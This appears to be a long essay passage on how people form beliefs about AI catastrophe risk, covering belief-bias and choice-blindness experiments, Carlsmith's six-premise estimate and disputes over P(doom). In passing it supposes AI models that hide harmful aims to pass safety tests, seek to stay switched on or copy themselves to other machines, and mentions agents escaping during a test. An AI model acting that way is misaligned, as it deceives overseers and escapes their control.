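Most people seem to recognise something like Van Leeuwen's division. *Evidence for multiple kinds of belief in theory of mind*, by Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, reports three experiments with 1,843 American adults. In the first, participants read one of several stories about a character's belief. One story was about Adam, who hears a rumour that his old friend John stole from a charity. Some participants read that Adam doubts the rumour because it doesn't fit what he knows about John, and that he would accept strong evidence. Others read that he doubts it out of loyalty and would resist even strong evidence.

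Participants then chose how to describe the belief. When the character's reason was something like loyalty, the odds of choosing "believes" over "thinks" were about 2.4 times as high, and the odds of choosing "decided to believe" over "decided whether to believe" were 2.7 times as high. Participants were also less willing to describe the belief as a probability. These differences remained after Vesga and colleagues controlled for how certain the character seemed.

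The second experiment reversed the question. Participants compared Alex, who says there is alien life on Earth, with Blaine, who says there is a 98% chance of it. They thought Blaine was more likely to have followed the evidence and to change position if it changed. Other participants judged statements on different subjects, including the claim that AI will never achieve human-like consciousness.

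In the third experiment, participants guessed whether Alex or Blaine had later done certain things. One was anonymously donating $1,000 to research on threats from aliens, which is pointless if there are no aliens. Another was becoming a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts, which shows a person's sympathies whether or not aliens exist. Participants associated Blaine more with the donation than with the spokesperson role. But on average they still thought Alex more likely to have done either, probably because Alex sounded more certain.

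If these results carry over to AI, listeners will think that people who state a P(doom) are more open to evidence, but less likely to act, than people who say flatly that AI will kill us. The listeners could easily be wrong, because among people who ask each other for a P(doom), having a number may be a way of fitting in.

The experiments also measure how people think about minds, which is only indirect evidence of how minds work. Vesga and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the studies to rule out a simpler possibility, that people recognise only one kind of belief, which loyalty and emotion can distort. They doubt this explanation because, in other research, many participants thought loyalty was a good reason to believe something.

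### Answers given to support a side

Some survey answers don't express beliefs. Americans often answer factual questions about politics and the economy in ways that make their own party look good. In experiments published in 2015, two teams, led by John Bullock and Markus Prior, offered some participants money for correct answers, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank. This suggests that part of the usual gap comes from people supporting their side when they gain nothing by answering correctly.

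Levy objects that people paid for correct answers may give whatever answer they think the experimenter considers correct. Someone who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures can still quote them to earn a dollar. Payment may also change people's answers by making them think harder, rather than reveal answers they already had. And many people have no opinion on such questions until someone asks, so there may be no existing belief to reveal.

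Levy finds another experiment, by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks, much more convincing. They showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Trump's was plainly smaller, but 15% of his voters said it was larger. Those voters can hardly have believed their answer, and the experiment offered no payment that could have changed it.

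Levy and colleagues also asked 1,044 people about an invented theory that the Canadian army was breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. About a tenth endorsed it. Of those who did, 68% also called man-made global warming a hoax, compared with 14% of everyone else. By these figures, those who endorsed the raccoon theory made up about a third of everyone who called global warming a hoax.

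Insincere answers are a bigger problem for surveys of rare opinions about AI than for surveys of common ones. The majority of Americans who told AP's pollsters that AI is developing too fast can't mostly have been joking. But suppose that 4% of respondents will agree to anything, and that a poll finds 6% who are certain AI will kill everyone within a year. Two-thirds of that group could be joking. Pollsters could check by asking whether respondents also agree with an absurd claim.

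Researchers can't pay people for correctly predicting extinction, but they could pay for accurate forecasts of what AI will be able to do in a year. If worried people predicted slower progress when paid for accuracy, or sceptics predicted faster progress, their unpaid answers were probably partly a show of allegiance. Levy's objection would be weaker here, because the experimenter wouldn't know the right answers either.

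### Applying the tests to AI

None of these experiments asked about an AI catastrophe, so we can only apply their tests to it by reasoning.

We might expect factual beliefs about AI to change with the evidence, and some do. Bengio and Hofstadter both brought their forecasts forward after seeing what new systems could do. But it can be hard to tell whether someone is responding to evidence correctly. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is hiding harmful aims. She expects a harmless model to pass a month of tests 95% of the time, and a model with hidden aims to pass 80% of the time, because it would be trying to pass. If the model passes, her estimate should fall only to about 17%. If it fails, her estimate should rise to 50%. An onlooker who saw only the small drop might think she was ignoring good news, though she is reasoning correctly. There would be more reason for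 suspicion if her estimate didn't fall at all after the model passed.

The same test applies to people who dismiss the danger. If the person who felt safe in 2023 because of Siri's failings is just as confident today, when AI can do far more, Siri was probably never the real reason. But a sceptic who always expected accidents, and expected companies to learn from them, needn't change his mind much after OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. It would help if each of them had said beforehand what would change his mind.

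The test of action is harder to apply here, because a 20% chance of catastrophe often doesn't call for unusual behaviour. People who have changed careers or stopped saving because of AI seem to hold something more like a factual belief. For others, we should look at whether the belief influences their thinking outside discussions of AI risk. Ruth might mention her 20% at every conference but forget it when her niece asks whether to begin ten years of medical training. She would then resemble the Christians who gave more on Sundays. However, Levy argues that even a genuine belief guides people only when it comes to mind, so the niece could remind Ruth of the 20% and see whether her advice changes.

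Her colleague could be inconsistent in a similar way. He might laugh at talk of dangerous AI over dinner, then insist at work that nobody run a new model outside a sealed test environment. He may only want to prevent small accidents, and still find the idea of extinction absurd. But if he privately worries about losing control of the model, his laughter at dinner reflected the people he was with more than his beliefs.

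Voluntary control is the least useful of these tests. Ruth probably couldn't make herself believe that the risk is zero, even for a large sum of money, and her colleague probably couldn't make himself believe it is 20%. Both can choose what to read and how much to think about the risk, but people can do that with any belief. When Musk spoke of deliberately suspending disbelief to stay motivated, he seemed to be describing control over his attention. An optimist who says "I choose to believe it will be fine" may likewise mean only that he refuses to dwell on the risk. If he means that he settled the question by choosing, he is describing something like a religious credence, and so is a pessimist who says he believes in doom out of loyalty to his friends.

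Most of what we know about people worried about AI fits Levy's explanation at least as well as Van Leeuwen's. Worried people often learn about the danger from others, and it isn't clear what an ordinary person should do about it. But the two explanations make different predictions. If Ruth doesn't act because she can't see what follows from her belief, a specific and realistic plan should make her more likely to act. If she holds the belief mainly to belong to a group, the plan should make little difference unless the group admires people who follow it, and her belief should fade if she moves to a job where nobody shares it.

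## Are conclusions about AI risk deduced from arguments or defended afterwards?

Ruth may not have reached her 20% by the argument she gives for it, even if it is an ordinary belief that guides what she does. Asking her would not settle this, because people can be sincerely wrong about where their opinions came from. Psychologists have shown this in experiments by controlling what people appeared to have chosen, then asking for their reasons.

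### Judging an argument by its conclusion

In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises. One argument had the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and it concluded that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow, since the premises leave open that every addictive thing is an expensive cigarette. What does follow from them is that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, report how often people accepted each kind of argument in the first experiment:

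| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows from the premises | 92% | 46% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 92% | 8% |

People accepted a believable conclusion just as often when it did not follow from the premises as when it did. Psychologists call the influence of believability on such judgements belief bias, and later studies have also found it, according to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*.

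Trippas and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 993 participants and found that, on average, people were about as good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones whether or not they believed the conclusion, but they accepted believable conclusions more readily. Many psychologists had inferred from results like those above that people reason better about conclusions they find unbelievable, which the pooled studies did not show in general. The pattern seemed to vary with people's reasoning ability.

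The participants presumably did not care much whether some addictive things are not cigarettes. Trippas and colleagues point out that belief bias differs from motivated reasoning because it doesn't depend on wanting a conclusion to be true. Ruth and her sceptical colleague could therefore judge the same argument about AI differently just because she finds a catastrophe more believable, even if neither of them prefers a particular conclusion.

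It is often sensible to judge an argument partly by how plausible its conclusion is. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* includes an argument that some wolves have elongated forelimbs, that all animals with elongated forelimbs fly, and that some wolves therefore fly. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who knows that wolves don't fly should reject a premise. Ruth's colleague may likewise think human extinction so improbable that some premise must be wrong, even if he can't say which. This is reasonable if he admits that he doubts the premises because of the conclusion. He would be rationalising if he picked a premise he had never doubted before and claimed that its weakness had convinced him.

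### Giving reasons for someone else's choice

In another kind of experiment, researchers secretly change what a person has chosen and ask her to explain the choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first, in which participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. Participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

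Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale, including one that governments should not be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism. The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper carrying some of the statements to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed with forbidding surveillance now appeared to have agreed with permitting it. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them.

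Participants noticed slightly less than half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two they were shown. Three raters who judged the explanations without knowing the original answers found that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had just expressed. Many of these people seemed to care about the issue. Unnoticed reversals moved answers by an average of 4.4 points, and people missed almost a third of the reversals of answers at either end of the scale.

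So Ruth's ability to defend her 20% fluently is poor evidence that she reasoned her way to it. She would probably notice if someone gave her a sheet that showed her answer as 2%, though, because she has thought about AI far longer than the people in the park had thought about some of the statements. Those people also had an ordinary reason to trust the sheet, since it seemed to show their own answers.

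The results don't support the simplest account of rationalisation either, in which a person's feeling is fixed and her arguments only defend it. Hall and colleagues point out that if feelings were fixed, the reversed statements should have felt wrong. People may instead have persuaded themselves as they spoke. Taya, Gupta and colleagues note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) that people in such experiments sometimes come to like the swapped option more. If Ruth learnt the argument for AI risk only to defend her colleagues' view, defending that view may have made her more sure of it.

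### How far people can bend their reasons

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can't make themselves believe whatever they like. When they want to reach a conclusion, they try to build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer. They search their memory for supporting facts and examine unwelcome evidence more strictly. This biased search may produce a good case where a fair search would have found a weak one, but if they can't find a case at all, they give up the conclusion. In experiments by Kunda and her colleagues, students who had been led to think that extraversion brings success came to see themselves as more outgoing, but shy students did not come to see themselves as highly outgoing.

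People have less room to rationalise when they know more about a subject. A shy student, for example, has years of evidence about her own shyness. Nobody has comparable evidence about superhuman AI, so people can defend a wide range of estimates of the risk without sounding plainly unreasonable. Kunda's account therefore gives more reason to suspect rationalisation about AI risk than about most questions, both among people who fear it and among people who dismiss it.

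The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization is Rational* (2020) that rationalisation can be useful. People often act out of instinct, habit or social convention instead of working out what to do, and those habits and conventions may contain useful information that nobody has put into words. When a person asks afterwards what beliefs and desires would have made her action sensible, and then adopts them, she turns some of this information into a form she can reason with.

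Suppose Ruth never lets a new model use the company's main servers, only because the engineer who trained her never did. When asked why, she makes up the reason that a model might copy itself to another machine. This could still be why the rule began, and it might lead her to notice that a backup server is exposed too. Her 20% could be useful in the same way if her colleagues' worry was a response to something real. But if they had only caught the worry from each other, finding reasons for it would turn a shared mood into a firm opinion. Cushman's argument is a good reason not to assume that rationalised beliefs are false, but Ruth can't use it to tell whether her colleagues were responding to something real.

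### Three tests

Someone who deduced a view and someone who rationalised it may give identical arguments, so we have to look for other differences. If Ruth deduced her 20% from the argument, her estimate should change when she changes her mind about a premise. The probabilities she gives for the steps should combine to about 20%. She should also have had the reasons before the number.

None of these tests is conclusive. Ruth may keep her 20% after dropping a premise because she has a second argument that doesn't need it. A person who has rationalised can adjust her probabilities until they fit. A conclusion often comes first in honest work too, as when a mathematician guesses a theorem is true and spends years looking for a proof. But someone who fails all three tests, and can't explain why, probably didn't get her view from her argument.

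### Carlsmith's six premises

Few people publish enough detail for anyone to apply the second test to them. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who found that the danger did not feel real, is an exception. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy.

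| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
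| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%, though he would add a percentage point or two for disasters of this kind that don't fit every premise.

Carlsmith also wrote a version with only three premises, which are that such systems become possible (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (35%), and that the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). These multiply to about 4.6%. If all six of the original premises are true, these three are too, so the shorter version should give a probability at least as high as the longer one. Its result is instead half a point lower, which changing the last figure from 20% to 23% would fix. A gap between 5% and 25% would be more worrying, but this mismatch is trivial for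 figures rounded to the nearest five points, especially since Carlsmith asks readers to hold his numbers very lightly.

Passing this test is only weak evidence of deduction, because Carlsmith tried to make his answers agree. He also reports that he could get anything from about 1% to about 40% by choosing low or high values for each premise, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Someone who wanted the answer to be 2% or 30% could therefore reach it with premises that look reasonable.

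In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Expecting such systems sooner can't explain the whole increase, because even certainty about the first premise would raise the product only to 7.9%. He must also have raised his probability for a later premise, or for disasters outside the argument. The updated report gives the new total but no new figures for the premises, so readers can't check whether the increase was the right size.

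Ruth could apply this test to herself. To reach 20% with six premises, she would need to give each a probability of about 76% on average. She might find that she believes every step that strongly. If her honest answers multiply to 3%, either she is relying on something outside the argument or she got the 20% from somewhere else.

### Whether long chains of premises make the answer too low

Yudkowsky thinks people who divide a prediction into many steps often get a misleadingly low probability, a mistake he calls the multiple stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican nominee for president. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination.

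Carlsmith lists three ways in which his own argument could lead to too low an estimate of the risk. It is hard to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true, so people may underestimate how much more likely they make the later ones. People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the estimate. And the conclusion could be true even if some of the premises are false.

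A blogger's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a good case for judging this dispute, puts the chance of catastrophe at 2.6% by multiplying the probabilities of five steps. The blogger gives a 90% chance that people build superhuman AI agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training then fails to make them safe, a 30% chance that more sophisticated methods fail too, a 40% chance that no alarming near miss leads people to shut AI down, and an 80% chance that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone. The blogger adds that even if every step had a 90% chance of going wrong, the total would be only 59%. To be 95% sure of catastrophe, someone would have to give the steps about 99% each on average.

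This is a strong argument against near certainty if the steps are separate obstacles, but they may share a cause. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI is hard to make safe. If it is hard, ordinary training and the more sophisticated methods each have a 60% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Overall, each fails 30% of the time. But both fail 15% of the time, rather than the 9% given by multiplying 30% by 30%, because the failure of ordinary training is a sign that the problem is hard. This correction raises the blogger's 2.6% to 4.3%. The blogger does say that each figure assumes the earlier safeguards have failed, and may already have allowed for this, but nobody else can tell whether the blogger really imagined that ordinary training had failed when choosing the second 30%.

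Adding steps can also make the estimated risk too high. Someone could argue that humanity will survive only if researchers find a way to make AI safe, every leading company uses it, governments stop everyone else, and nobody steals a dangerous model. If each step has an 80% chance, humanity has only a 41% chance of surviving. Either outcome will look unlikely if an author describes it as needing several things to happen.

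The dispute is therefore mostly about how AI catastrophes would happen rather than arithmetic. A low estimate is reasonable if any one of several safeguards would be enough, but not if all of them have to work. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the blogger's fourth step because they think an AI capable of killing everyone would not give itself away by a clumsy attempt, and that people might draw the wrong lesson from the failures of weaker systems. Guessing a total without the steps doesn't solve the problem either because, as Carlsmith points out, some events do need many things to happen, and a short argument can hide them. The best check is probably to write the argument in several ways, as he did, and see whether the answer stays about the same.

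### Whether people's conclusions move

The blogger passes the first test in a small way. After learning that an advanced AI model could probably run on a personal computer, the blogger raised the estimate for the last step from 70% to 80%. This raised the product from 2.3% to 2.6%, the figure the blogger now gives.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, mostly academic researchers, and asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

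People who knew concepts from AI safety research, such as scalable oversight and instrumental convergence, tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But only about 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% is about four people. Knowing about instrumental convergence was only weakly linked to rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation). People may also study AI safety because they are already worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship, so they had probably chosen the subject for that reason.

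Field then had participants read one of four texts and answer the questions about AI risk again. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings did not have a clearly greater effect than the news article.

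If unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, we might have expected a larger change. But only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. A short extract may also leave a reader's premises unchanged, because she has heard the argument before or finds it unconvincing. Her conclusion should then stay the same even if she deduced it from them. In a better experiment, researchers would ask participants which premise mattered most to them, give them evidence about it, and then check whether they had changed their minds about both the premise and the risk.

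Longer discussion has not produced much agreement either. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published a study of AI risk in which people on opposite sides worked together to find out why they disagreed (an "adversarial collaboration"). According to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), small groups of experts held structured discussions for months, and the two sides moved only a little closer. AI was much less capable then, so the discussions don't show how far apart the same people would be now.

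The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideally rational people who start from the same probabilities can't disagree once each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows it, and so on. The experts probably started from very different probabilities, so their failure to converge doesn't show that either side was rationalising. If one person begins at 0.1% and another at 20%, evidence that doubles the odds of catastrophe should move them to 0.2% and 33%, which widens the gap between them in percentage points.

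Koçak and colleagues used three language models to pick out conclusions about AI's effects, and the premises behind them, in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast from 2018 to March 2026. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, then looked for the basic points on which the two arguments conflicted. About 40% of these points concerned cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, 19% concerned present facts, and 11% concerned values.

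One pair was Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superhuman AI can't be controlled. LeCun argues that AI will improve gradually, so people will have time to develop defences. Yampolskiy argues that AI systems will keep improving and modifying themselves, and that nobody gets a second chance after an existential catastrophe. Neither thinks extinction would be acceptable. We could apply the first test by asking LeCun how worried he would be if AI improved suddenly, and Yampolskiy how worried he would be if mistakes were recoverable. If either man's answer stayed the same, his conclusion did not depend much on that premise.

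The study can't show that the speakers deduced their views from arguments. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning people express may not be what produced their opinions. For 76% of the conclusions about AI, the models also had to add at least one premise that the speaker had left out, on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent. This makes the arguments look more coherent than they may have been. We would also expect people who were rationalising to make forecasts and claims about causes, because nobody can check these yet. Still, if speakers mean what they say about their values, new evidence about AI could bring their views closer together.

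### An argument from 1879

The third test is whether the conclusion came before the reasons. In a chapter of George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the narrator fears that machines will learn to repair and reproduce themselves and eventually replace people. In an online discussion of the chapter, one commenter argued that if a Victorian writer could foresee today's worries, people who expect an AI catastrophe can't have got their view from the technical details of modern AI. On this view, they may simply feel that artificial life is bad and have found technical reasons afterwards.

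Several people objected that new evidence can support an old idea. Leonardo da Vinci thought people could build flying machines, but the Wright brothers still had good technical reasons to expect theirs to fly. The commenter replied that it takes little evidence to think an AI catastrophe possible, and that the argument was about people who think it more likely than not.

This is a fairer version of the argument, and we can calculate how much evidence it would take to answer it. Suppose someone would have put the risk at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, before knowing anything about modern AI. To reach Ruth's 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, they would need evidence that is 4.75 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. To reach 95%, they would need evidence that is 361 times as likely, which is a lot to get from studying today's models. Someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe therefore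 either has very strong technical evidence or was already quite pessimistic for more general reasons, which could still be good ones.

New evidence can also raise someone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by a particular date without changing their view of how dangerous AI would be. Suppose Ruth has always thought there would be a 50% chance of catastrophe if superhuman AI arrived. Before modern AI she gave it a 5% chance of arriving by 2046, and now she gives it 40%. Her estimate of a catastrophe by 2046 has risen from 2.5% to 20%, entirely because recent progress has led her to expect superhuman AI sooner. The commenter objected that people could always have expected such AI to arrive eventually, so an earlier arrival should not by itself make them more pessimistic. That is right about the chance of a catastrophe at any time, but an earlier arrival does raise the chance of one by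 2046.

The commenter's original argument would also discredit optimists. People in 1879 could have said that machines have no souls, that tools always serve their makers, or that God would protect us. A modern sceptic who says that language models have no goals of their own reaches much the same conclusion for a more technical reason. If Eliot's chapter showed that worried people's technical reasons were not the real basis for their worry, those older reassurances would also show that the sceptic's technical reason was not the real basis for the sceptic's optimism.

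It would be more informative to follow particular people and see whether their reasons change while their conclusions stay the same. Carlsmith notes that several writers have criticised the case for AI risk for drifting in this way. Earlier versions often relied on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, or on AI that single-mindedly maximises some quantity, and his own argument relies on neither. He replies that he still has the same basic idea, that powerful AI agents with the wrong goals might have reason to take power from people. This is a good answer for someone who always relied on that idea, but someone who once thought a sudden leap was essential and then stopped expecting one should have become less worried, unless they had found another reason for concern.

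The same applies to a sceptic who once felt safe because Siri worked badly and now gives a different reason for feeling safe. Bengio does better on this test because he changed his forecast when he became alarmed.

If Ruth got her 20% estimate from her colleagues and learnt the argument later, she fails the third test, whatever she does now. But she could still pass the first test. If she decided that one of the premises was only half as likely as she had thought, and lowered her estimate to 10%, her view would now depend on the argument.

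## Do motives shape views about AI risk, and on which side?

Ruth may have taken her 20% from her colleagues because she wanted to fit in. People on both sides of the debate about AI risk attribute their opponents' views to personal motives like this. Those who worry say sceptics are protecting their salaries or peace of mind, and sceptics reply that worried people enjoy the attention or need a cause.

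### What a sceptic might gain

Money is the most obvious motive for dismissing the risk. The novelist Upton Sinclair wrote that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Ruth's sceptical colleague owns shares in their employer and would face an awkward decision if he thought its products might kill everyone. But Ruth owns the same shares, and she puts the risk at 20%. Among people with far more money at stake, the heads of Nvidia and Meta have mostly dismissed the danger, while Altman and Amodei have warned of it. Money may lead all four to give lower estimates, but it can't easily explain why they differ.

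Professional identity could shape the views even of someone who doesn't care about money. If AI is dangerous, a researcher who has spent decades on neural networks might have to ask whether his life's work was a mistake. The best-known example is Yoshua Bengio's account of the years when he understood the argument for the risk but went on happily with his research. He had an apparent motive, since taking the argument to heart would have spoilt his enjoyment of the work.

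Bengio can reliably report what he read, how he felt and what he did next, but he couldn't observe what caused him to set the argument aside. The people in the park who defended opinions they had never held also gave their reasons sincerely. He then expected human-level AI to be a long way off, which could explain why he set the argument aside even if enjoying his job played no part. He can't relive those years with the same forecast and a job he enjoyed less, so he can't tell how much the enjoyment mattered. His memory may also mislead him, because someone who has changed his mind can come to see his old view as resistance when it was an ordinary mistake. Notes he made at the time would be better evidence, especially if they showed that he checked alarming arguments more strictly than reassuring ones.

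Trippenbach and colleagues proposed that people avoid thinking about AI catastrophe because they avoid thinking about death. If so, people who dismiss AI risk should also tend to put off making a will or seeing a doctor, but they might worry as much as anyone else about risks that don't threaten their lives, such as losing a job. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments already gave some reason to doubt this explanation.

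Some people who worry about AI risk think their own side's manner puts others off. If a software developer first hears about extinction risk from somebody shrill, he may lump that person in with other activists who annoy him and stop listening. This is partly sensible, because someone who can't assess an argument has to go by his impression of the speaker. It looks more like bias if he still won't consider the argument when a calm person he respects makes it.

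### What a worried person might gain

In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, the commentator daveshap says that Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark mistook fame for a sign that they were right. He argues that their wealth and status now depend on predicting doom, which gives them a reason to keep predicting it. As an example, he says Tegmark was a niche scientist until he began to warn about AI.

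Fame is a poor explanation for Yudkowsky's views on AI risk. He had spent about two decades on the problem by the time his book with Soares came out, according to *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, an article about the book. He started out wanting to speed up the creation of superhuman AI, and fame in his forties can't have caused him to reverse that view years earlier. The reversal also shows that he could once give up a position he had argued for, though fame might make it harder for him to change his mind again.

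Rewards of this kind are available to both sides. The philosopher Dan Williams describes a "marketplace of rationalizations", in which people who want to believe something give attention, money or status to those who supply good reasons for it. If people need a respectable case for what they want to believe, as Kunda argued, others can make a living by writing one. A reader who wants to stay calm about AI can subscribe to a newsletter that mocks the worriers, and a frightened reader can find one that confirms her fears each week. If Williams is right, the number of good-sounding arguments on each side partly reflects how many people want them, so the number a reader has collected is weak evidence for her view.

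An article published by the Social Science Research Council treats warnings of an AI apocalypse as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties", because they resemble earlier prophecies of the end of the world. The resemblance is real, and the failure of so many prophecies is a reason to be wary of a new one, but the resemblance doesn't show that anxiety produced the belief. Carlsmith accepted the argument while feeling almost nothing, so anxiety probably doesn't explain his view. It is a more plausible explanation for the anxious content writer who could not stop reading about AI.

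Believing in a coming catastrophe can also be comforting. According to an article from Religion News Service, some religious believers find talk of the end of the world reassuring because it shows God's power and they believe they are on his side. The article compares them with people who respond to visions of an AI apocalypse by trying to control the technology themselves. This might describe some founders of AI companies, but it fits Soares poorly, since he thinks that nobody could control such a system and that everyone should stop trying to build one. A campaigner like him could instead find meaning in trying to save the world, but this would not show that the danger is imaginary, since nurses and firefighters can find meaning in fighting real dangers.

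Group loyalty, which Van Leeuwen thinks motivates many religious beliefs, is the motive most likely to affect Ruth. Her friends might think less of her if she said the risk was one in a thousand, and her sceptical colleague's friends might laugh at him if he said it was 20%.

### The charge that it is all a worldview

*The AI doomers are not making an argument* claims more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares's case and the rival view that AI is a normal technology are both worldviews, in which basic assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence, predictions and values all support each other. A faulty assumption or hidden value is then hard to spot from outside. The writer, who trained in philosophy, usually finds it easy to compare an argument with a counterargument, but could not do so here, as each view seemed convincing until the writer turned to the other.

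The criticism applies to both sides, despite the title. Suppose an AI system passes a month of safety tests. Someone who thinks of AI as a normal technology sees engineers solving a problem, while Yudkowsky may see a system that has learnt to pass tests. Each interpretation makes sense given the rest of the person's view, and makes that view look stronger to them.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares more specifically for relying on parables and analogies and not laying out their premises cleanly. One of their book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. This may be a fair criticism of the book, but a reader who feels she must accept or reject the whole story could start with Carlsmith's list of premises or the sceptical blogger's list of steps.

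A person's worldview is a motive only when she would lose something by giving it up, such as a sense of purpose or most of her friends. Having a worldview doesn't show that her view is mistaken, because a good theory also connects assumptions, evidence and predictions.

### Motives that fit any answer

A critic can find a motive for whatever Ruth says about AI risk. If she says 20%, the critic can say she wants to belong to a group of serious people. If she lowers her estimate to 1%, the critic can say she is protecting her salary, and if she says she doesn't know, that she is avoiding an argument. Because the critic could have explained any of these answers this way, we learn very little from the explanation about why she gave one of them.

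A motive explains more if it predicts who will believe what, or in which direction people will make mistakes. Comparing employees of AI companies with outsiders isn't enough to test the effect of money, because people who fear AI may refuse to work there. A better test would follow the same employees through a change they didn't choose. If their shares lost most of their value because of an accounting scandal, and their estimates of AI risk then rose, owning the shares had probably been keeping those estimates down. Researchers running a trial of an anxiety treatment could likewise ask participants about AI before and after. If general anxiety makes people worry about AI, participants who receive the treatment should become less worried about AI than those who don't.

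Knowing which way a motive pushed someone would help us decide how much to learn from what they say. Suppose that well-informed shareholders call the risk high 40% of the time when the evidence is alarming and 10% of the time when it is reassuring. Because a warning from one of them is four times as likely when the evidence is alarming, it should raise a listener's estimate of the chance that the evidence is alarming from 20% to 50%. Campaigners who depend on donations might call the risk high 90% of the time when the evidence is alarming and 60% of the time when it is reassuring. A warning from one of them should raise the same estimate only to 27%. By the same reasoning, reassurance is more informative from a campaigner than from a shareholder.

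These figures are invented, and they would not fit a shareholder who gains status among his friends by sounding worried. But they show why a motive's size and direction matter, not just its existence.

### Parking permits and self-driving cars

In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) tested which way people err when they read simple tables of results. They measured how positive and how negative German adults felt about AI, then asked them to read the tables. They also asked whether the government should regulate AI more strictly. The first study had 1,692 participants and the second had 2,464, recruited from an online panel with quotas for age, gender, education and region.

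In the first study, the table showed how many parking permit applicants were satisfied with how an office had handled their applications. In one version, human clerks had 348 satisfied applicants and 98 dissatisfied ones, while an AI system had 202 and 41. The clerks had more satisfied applicants, but the AI had the higher satisfaction rate, 83% compared with 78%. Another version swapped the figures, so the clerks had the higher rate. Other participants saw the same figures for "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", with no mention of AI. All participants then chose which of the two performed better.

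With neutral labels, people's attitudes to AI made no difference to their answers. With the human and AI labels, people whose attitudes strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who saw neutral labels, and those whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. Since only 52% of all answers were correct, the gap between these two groups is roughly the difference between 70% and 30% correct.

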